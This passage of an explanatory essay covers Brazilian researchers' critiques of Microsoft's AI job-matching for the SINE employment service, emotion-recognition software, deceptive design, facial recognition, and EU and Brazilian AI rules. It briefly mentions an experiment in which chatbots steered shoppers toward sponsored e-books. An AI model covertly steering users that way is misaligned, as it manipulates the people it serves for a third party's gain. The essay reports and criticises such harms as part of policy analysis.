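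Counting hires per offer would correct the mistake in this example, because those rates are equal. This count requires data on unsuccessful referrals as well as successful ones, and officials said the system would take account of both. Neither Microsoft nor the ministry disclosed how SINE's model used that information, so it is unclear whether the model would have made the same mistake. Even a correct count would still reflect employers' prejudice, since a group that employers reject unfairly has fewer hires per offer.

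Bruno and her colleagues found no evidence that the algorithm was biased by race, sex or age, but they could not rule out bias without the model's specifications. They reject the idea that algorithmic decisions are bound to discriminate. They were also worried about a simpler change, which would let employers read a full CV before the interview. SINE had withheld CVs until the interview to prevent discrimination. Race and sex would stay hidden, but an employer could now reject someone on paper who might have done well in person.

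Profiling could offset some of this if it brought extra help to the people left out by the matching. It could also leave them with a course instead of a job offer. The outcome would depend on how staff used the ranking, which the agreement did not specify.

### Who could object?

The second risk is that workers would not understand the system well enough to challenge it. The researchers saw no sign that SINE would tell people how it calculated their chances, which profile it had put them in, or even that it was profiling them. When the researchers asked how it would deal with errors, officials promised to permit only "positive discriminations" without explaining how they would check. Officials added that the algorithm would learn from cases where workers ignored a recommendation, which might improve later recommendations but would not give workers a way to complain about one.

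Brazil's data protection law gives people the right to an explanation of an automated decision, within the limits of commercial secrecy, and the right to ask for a review. But Bolsonaro vetoed the guarantee that a human would carry out the review, so the review could also be automated. Workers also had little influence over the design. Some took part in the consultation in Brasília, and their representatives on the funding council voted on opening the database, but those representatives had no part in the decision to adopt the AI tools.

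The surveillance scholar Simone Browne asked at a Lavits symposium who can opt out, and Bruno and her co-authors take up her question. A well-paid engineer can ignore SINE and look for work through her contacts, but a janitor who depends on the service has to accept its terms, and formal consent to the use of his data would change very little for him.

### What Microsoft stood to gain

The third risk is that Microsoft would influence public policy. The software would list the digital skills that workers needed and send the list to Escola do Trabalhador 4.0, an online training programme run with Microsoft. Bruno, Faltay and Pereira note in *Automatização e Desemprego*, a later chapter on the same case, that the vast majority of the programme's courses dealt with Microsoft's own software and technologies. The earlier, broader programme had included courses in health, tourism and natural resources.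 Microsoft was therefore helping both to decide which skills unemployed Brazilians lacked and to provide the training, although the most common vacancy in the employment service was on a production line.

The researchers found no labour-market study that justified the choice of courses. The mismatch shows that the government had given a supplier a large say in training policy without publishing its reasons. The courses weren't necessarily useless, since digital skills may help a factory worker find a better job.

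The argument about data is more speculative. Microsoft has owned LinkedIn since 2016, and knowledge of what millions of workers look for and where they fail would be valuable to it. The agreement barred the ministry from handing over information protected by tax, corporate or commercial secrecy. The researchers found no clear safeguard for more general knowledge about the labour market, and they regard its transfer as a form of data extractivism. But they do not show that Microsoft used SINE's data for its own business. The agreement also let the ministry change supplier and did not oblige it to buy anything, although Microsoft kept the rights to the products the system ran on.

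### What became of the system

All three risks are also predictions, because the system was not yet running when Bruno and her colleagues did their research. They say nobody could yet assess its effects. It was due to start in the first quarter of 2021. In April 2021 Microsoft announced that the AI tools were also being introduced at SINE's physical centres, starting in the states of Paraná, Minas Gerais, Ceará and Bahia, where staff would use them to give workers individual advice.

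Bruno and colleagues had found no more recent public information when they wrote their chapter in 2022. The agreement would have expired in February 2023 unless the two sides extended it. The two studies cannot show whether the tools are still in use in 2026, or whether any group of workers received fewer offers because of them. Testing the first risk would require SINE's records of which workers saw which vacancies before and after the change.

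An announcement is also weak evidence that a system works as described. In Paraguay, official sources reported that the public employment system had adopted AI in 2019. For *EmpleaPY*, Sequera and Cuevas (2024) reviewed the government's job portal and interviewed ministry officials between April and July 2024. They found that the current version did not use AI in the proper sense, though the labour ministry planned to introduce automated decisions within months.

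Poland's employment service began using such a system to profile unemployed people in 2014. Critics found that the tool was opaque and tended to discriminate. According to Bruno and her colleagues, the government stopped using it in 2019, after the constitutional court ruled against how it used data. The Polish case makes their concerns about SINE more plausible, but it does not show what happened in Brazil.

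### Dependence beyond the job portal

Firmino and Bruno see agreements like SINE's as part of a wider trend in which large technology companies supply AI to Latin American governments and gain access to national databases. Their best numerical evidence of dependence is the figure of about 80% from the survey of South American public universities mentioned earlier.

Cruz, Diniz and colleagues (2024) give a newer and wider count in *Mapeamento da plataformização da educação pública superior*. They looked up the public internet record that shows which server receives each institution's email. If the record points to Google, the university has very probably adopted Google's package of education software as well. On 10 April 2024 they checked addresses in 20 Latin American countries and obtained valid results for 646 email domains (the part of an address after the @ sign). Google handled the mail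 for 58% of them and Microsoft for 18%.

This does not mean dependence has fallen from 80%, because the new count includes more countries and counts email domains. A university may have several domains, since some faculties choose their own provider. Lavits funded an earlier stage of the mapping and campaigns on the subject, but anyone can repeat the check because the records are public.

An email provider doesn't decide which courses a student can see, so it has much less power over her than a job-matching system has over someone out of work. Public universities also don't have to rely on these two companies. In Uruguay, 85% of the domains used the institutions' own servers.

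## How do these researchers think AI that reads emotions and steers choices should be governed?

In *IA emocional e design capcioso*, Bruno, Faltay and colleagues (2024) argue for a ban, or at least a moratorium, on software that claims to read emotions. They are less definite about design that steers choices, because they think lawmakers who try to stop manipulation start from a mistaken idea of what a person is. They conclude that neither individuals nor the law can settle how much control people have over their own minds, and that people have to keep working on that question together.

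### From clicks to faces and voices

For decades most AI researchers wrote a program's rules in advance. Neural networks learn from examples instead, so they need large amounts of varied data. The big platforms had this data because so much of people's communication passed through them. Bruno and colleagues describe a loop in which plentiful data improved the learning machines, and the machines gave companies a reason to turn more of life into data, including emotions. This explains the demand for data in general, but the interest in emotions probably owes at least as much to advertisers, who pay to reach people in a receptive mood.

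Bruno's laboratory in Rio, MediaLab.UFRJ, has followed these technologies since 2018. The first generation inferred moods from what people did online, such as the posts they liked or how fast they typed. In a survey of cases published in 2024, the laboratory found that developers had also begun to analyse small facial movements, the pitch and speed of a voice, heartbeat, and the electrical activity of the skin. This makes refusal harder, because people can't easily stop their voices from tightening in the way they can choose not to press a "sad" button.

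### The case against emotional AI

Software that reads emotions from faces mostly relies on the work of the American psychologist Paul Ekman. He studied the Fore people of Papua New Guinea, who had had little contact with the West, to find out whether people everywhere express and recognise emotions in the same way. He concluded that they do, although he knew little of the Fore's language or culture. His model had six basic emotions: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. Other researchers at the time disputed that the model was universal.

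Bruno and her co-authors, following the media scholars Andrew McStay and Kate Crawford, argue that engineers adopted the model because it suited their machines. A short list of emotions, each matched to a facial expression, gives a program labels to learn. An engineer can label thousands of photographs "angry", but the list has no label for a woman who is angry with her brother and hiding it from the guests.

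The scientific objection comes chiefly from the neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who holds that people learn emotional expressions in particular cultures and situations. Bruno and her colleagues report that Barrett found no evidence that humans or machines can detect emotions from patterns of facial movement. Software can detect a frown, but the person frowning may be angry, concentrating or facing the sun. The errors may also affect some groups more than others. When Lauren Rhue tested emotion software from Microsoft and Face++ in 2018, she found that it tended to attribute more negative emotions, such as anger and contempt, to Black people.

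A wrong reading can still decide who gets a job. Suppose an employer uses software to score video interviews for enthusiasm, and it gives a low score to a keen candidate with a flat voice. She is rejected, and she can hardly dispute a score based on movements she didn't know she was making. Human interviewers misread faces too, but a candidate misread by one interviewer can try another firm, whereas the same software may repeat its mistake at every firm that buys it.

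If the software became accurate, the objection about bad science would no longer apply, but the objection that people cannot contest the result would. The second is therefore a stronger reason for a permanent ban. Bruno and colleagues want the ban or moratorium to cover security and all uses by technology corporations, as well as work and education.

### Deceptive design

Deceptive design leads users into choices they did not mean to make. The designer Harry Brignull began naming such tricks, which he called "dark patterns", in 2010. There are now 16 categories, including false urgency and making people feel ashamed to decline. Bruno and her co-authors' main example is Uber. Before May 2023, passengers could see the cancel button as soon as they requested a ride. After an update, they had to open "Trip information" and give a reason before they could cancel, even if no driver had accepted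 the ride. The change therefore wasn't simply a way to protect drivers from late cancellations.

Two extra taps and a question are a small obstacle, and the article gives no figures on how many passengers gave up. The example is useful mainly because anyone can see the trick once it is pointed out. The legal scholar Mark Leiser, whom the article cites, thinks deception is moving from the visible screen into the system behind it, which can keep adjusting what each user encounters. The experiment in which chatbots steered people towards sponsored e-books is close to what he describes, since the shoppers had no hidden button to find.

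### Neither autonomous nor helpless

When advertisers argue against limits on data collection, they present users as rational people who knowingly trade their data for relevant offers. Yet they promise clients techniques that work because these same users are predictably irrational. The article takes this observation from the media scholars Anthony Nadler and Lee McGuigan.

Bruno and colleagues think lawmakers risk a similar mistake. Lawmakers may try to protect a person who would choose freely if nobody interfered, or a permanently vulnerable person who needs a guardian, and the researchers believe neither exists. They quote Freud's remark that the ego is not master in its own house, and add that people form their desires through relations with other people and with the things they use, so removing all influence would not uncover a truer self. In her 2022 chapter, Bruno had already proposed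 asking instead which networks of influence we want to build.

Digital sovereignty usually refers to a state's control over its technology and data. These researchers extend the idea to persons, calling it the sovereignty of the subject, but treat it as a shared task. People build together the conditions under which they choose, even if some of their choices turn out to be biased or mistaken. The rules and settings must stay open to dissent and revision.

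The researchers point to unequal power to explain what is wrong with manipulation if no one is autonomous to begin with, and how it differs from a friend's praise of a restaurant. A few companies know a great deal about their users, pursue their own business aims, and leave users little room to know what is being done, negotiate over it or contest it. We can ask a friend why she likes the restaurant and recommend another in return, but a rejected candidate can't question or respond to an emotion score in this way.

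This answer explains why secret scoring is worse than open persuasion, and it gives regulators a test they can apply, which is whether people can find out about a decision, object to it and get it changed. But manipulation can't be wrong only because of inequality. A man can manipulate his equally prosperous brother out of money without any advantage in power, and a doctor can know far more than her patient and still treat him honestly. To separate these cases, we have to ask whether the influence bypasses the other person's ability to weigh reasons. People also need that ability to contest a decision, so the answer still relies on a modest kind of autonomy, which comes in degrees and depends on circumstances. Many defenders of autonomy ask for no more than that. Laws against false advertising, for example, don't depend on buyers being immune to influence.

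The article mainly adds the argument that if people's surroundings shape their ability to choose, another consent box will do little, and those affected need a say in the design. It doesn't explain who would decide when they disagree.

### The rules in late 2026

The researchers wrote with the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and Brazil's AI bill in mind. The Brazilian Senate approved the bill in December 2024 (Brasil de Fato, 2024). The table compares both texts with the demands of Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of more than 50 Brazilian digital rights groups. The Brazilian text and the demands come from the coalition's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), a briefing for the Chamber of Deputies.

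| | EU AI Act | Brazil's bill, August 2025 | The coalition's demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Banned if it materially distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm | Banned if the system's purpose is to induce harmful behaviour | Remove the test of purpose |
| Emotion recognition | Banned at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons; high-risk elsewhere | High-risk | Ban in public and semi-open places, except in supervised therapy |
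| Live facial recognition in public | Banned for policing, with exceptions | Banned, with four exceptions | Ban for public security, with no exceptions |
| Feeds built to maximise time and engagement | Not listed as high-risk | Not listed as high-risk | List as high-risk when they threaten rights |

The European rule on manipulation only partly fits these researchers' criticism. It applies when a technique "appreciably" impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, which treats autonomy as a matter of degree. It protects people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or their social or economic situation, which can change. The requirement of significant harm is a bigger obstacle for anyone who shares Bruno's worries, because a feed that takes ten minutes a day from millions of people may never harm any one of them significantly.

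On emotion recognition, the article repeats a 2022 objection from the campaign group Access Now that a draft of the Act would cover only data capable of identifying a person, leaving out signals such as sweating. The final definition of biometric data dropped that condition. But it still covers only bodily and behavioural measurements, so a company that infers sadness from the words someone types to a chatbot appears to fall outside it. The Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and education, so the ban never applied to policing. The article instead blames the exception for medical and safety reasons for allowing emotion recognition in predictive policing.

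Europe's bans on manipulation and emotion recognition have applied since February 2025. Since August 2026 organisations have also had to tell people when they use emotion recognition on them, with some exceptions for law enforcement. The heavier duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight, will come later. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the EU postponed them by 16 months for a group of uses that includes emotion recognition and hiring. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real, but her complaint is the opposite of Bruno's, since she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. The EU has also added to the list of bans. A ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images took effect on 2 December 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI ‘nudification'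 apps comes into force* (2026).

Brazil still had no such law on 1 October 2026, when the Chamber was debating the bill with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). In a 2024 submission on the bill, Coalizão Direitos na Rede and its partners had already cited press reports that schools in the state of Paraná were monitoring pupils' emotions through facial recognition. The European ban would cover this unless the school had a medical or safety reason, but the Brazilian bill would allow it under conditions.

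Two other Brazilian proposals come closer to these researchers' concern with power and contestation. In June 2026 a Chamber committee approved a bill that would give consumers a right to human review of automated decisions and require audits for discrimination (TeleSíntese, *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA*, 2026). The bill would restore much of what Bolsonaro's veto removed from the data protection law. The second proposal would give Cade, the competition authority, more power over large platforms. Deputies were still negotiating it in mid-November (Vilanova, *Votação do PL das big techs deverá ficar para a próxima semana*, 2026). A competition law can confront monopolies, as Bruno's 2022 chapter called for regulation to do, without relying on a theory of the subject.

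### The campaign against facial recognition

Lavits has worked most directly on legislation against facial recognition. By 2022, Firmino and Bruno write, legislators had begun or introduced bills to ban it in three cities (Curitiba, Recife and Rio) and two states (Paraná and Rio de Janeiro). The network helped to connect activists, social movements and legislators, and hoped for a federal ban that would override local rules. Firmino and Bruno argue mainly that the technology's errors would fall disproportionately on Black people, who make up 54% of Brazil's population but 85% of the people police stop in its cities.

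The federal bill falls well short of what these researchers wanted. It bans live facial recognition in public places but lets police use it in some criminal investigations, to find missing people or respond to grave threats, to catch people committing crimes punishable by more than two years in prison, and to recapture fugitives or serve arrest warrants. The last exception could undo much of the ban, because finding one wanted person with a camera means scanning everyone who passes. Coalizão Direitos na Rede argues that the exceptions would legalise a good part of what police already do.

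Supporters of the exceptions can argue that a complete ban would let some dangerous fugitives go free. In response, the coalition cites cases of mistaken identity, including that of an elderly man in São Paulo whom the system confused with a fugitive rapist. These cases show that the harm is real, but weighing it against the arrests would require figures on how often each occurs.

### Building and using other technologies

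*Tecnopolítica* also covers what people do with technology themselves. In *Experiências com tecnoativistas*, a chapter of the 2018 Lavits book, Parra describes his work with activists who use encryption to protect privacy and anonymity. Some regard legal regulation as a lost battle and try to build privacy into the technology. Parra thinks they underestimate how much law, ownership and habit affect what a tool does, and he favours combining technical and legal measures.

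Parra's central idea is that privacy resembles clean air or public health. Someone who installs an app that copies her contacts also gives away her friends' data, and they can't prevent it. The activists respond with free software, which anyone may inspect, networks that have no central owner, and prototypes and infrastructure of their own. Their messages still cross cables and devices that belong to others, and Parra concludes that complete independence isn't possible. Six years before the article on emotional AI, he was already arguing that autonomy and sovereignty needed new definitions. His chapter explains why activists work as they do, but doesn't measure how well their tools protect people.

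The drone mapping of Vila Autódromo took the same approach with a camera. The city already had aerial views of the community, and the drone photographs gave residents facing removal their own. Saliba describes a related project, #droneacademy, which taught people in Rio to build drones from cheap parts and mobile phones and to fly them. Drones are not tied to any particular politics, and Parra himself mentions people who use them to spy on their neighbours. The photographs did not stop the city from clearing most of Vila Autódromo before the 2016 Olympics, and only about 20 families stayed.

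### Does the theory leave room for action?

Corrêa and Cocco (2024), in *Capitalismo de vigilância e lutas algorítmicas*, an article in the Brazilian journal *MATRIZes*, criticise theories of surveillance capitalism, mainly Zuboff's, as economically determinist. In their view, these theories describe a new form of capitalism that absorbs society and makes behaviour automatic, which leaves critics able only to denounce it. Corrêa and Cocco would start from people's struggles, such as the protests that spread across the United States in 2020 after passers-by filmed a policeman killing George Floyd in Minneapolis and the videos circulated online. Delivery couriers also organised strikes during the pandemic, which succeeded partly because customers supported them.

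Some Lavits research is open to Corrêa and Cocco's criticism. Bruno's "hijacking of the future" resembles the blocked future they object to. Bruno and colleagues also say that automated emotional inference leaves no margin for any autonomy, which, taken literally, would rule out the collective resistance they call for a few pages later. Firmino and Bruno write mainly about the risks that companies passed on to couriers, while Corrêa and Cocco see workers who fought back.

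The charge fits the network's practice much less well. Corrêa and Cocco borrow the word *sousveillance*, watching from below, for what the witnesses in Minneapolis did, and it also fits the drone mapping. Campaigning for a ban also makes sense only if the outcome isn't already decided. A criticism that is harder to answer is that the network's examples are small. An encrypted server or a map of one neighbourhood doesn't change how a large platform earns money. The Floyd videos reached far more people, but through the platforms' own networks, which supports Parra's view that there is no complete outside.
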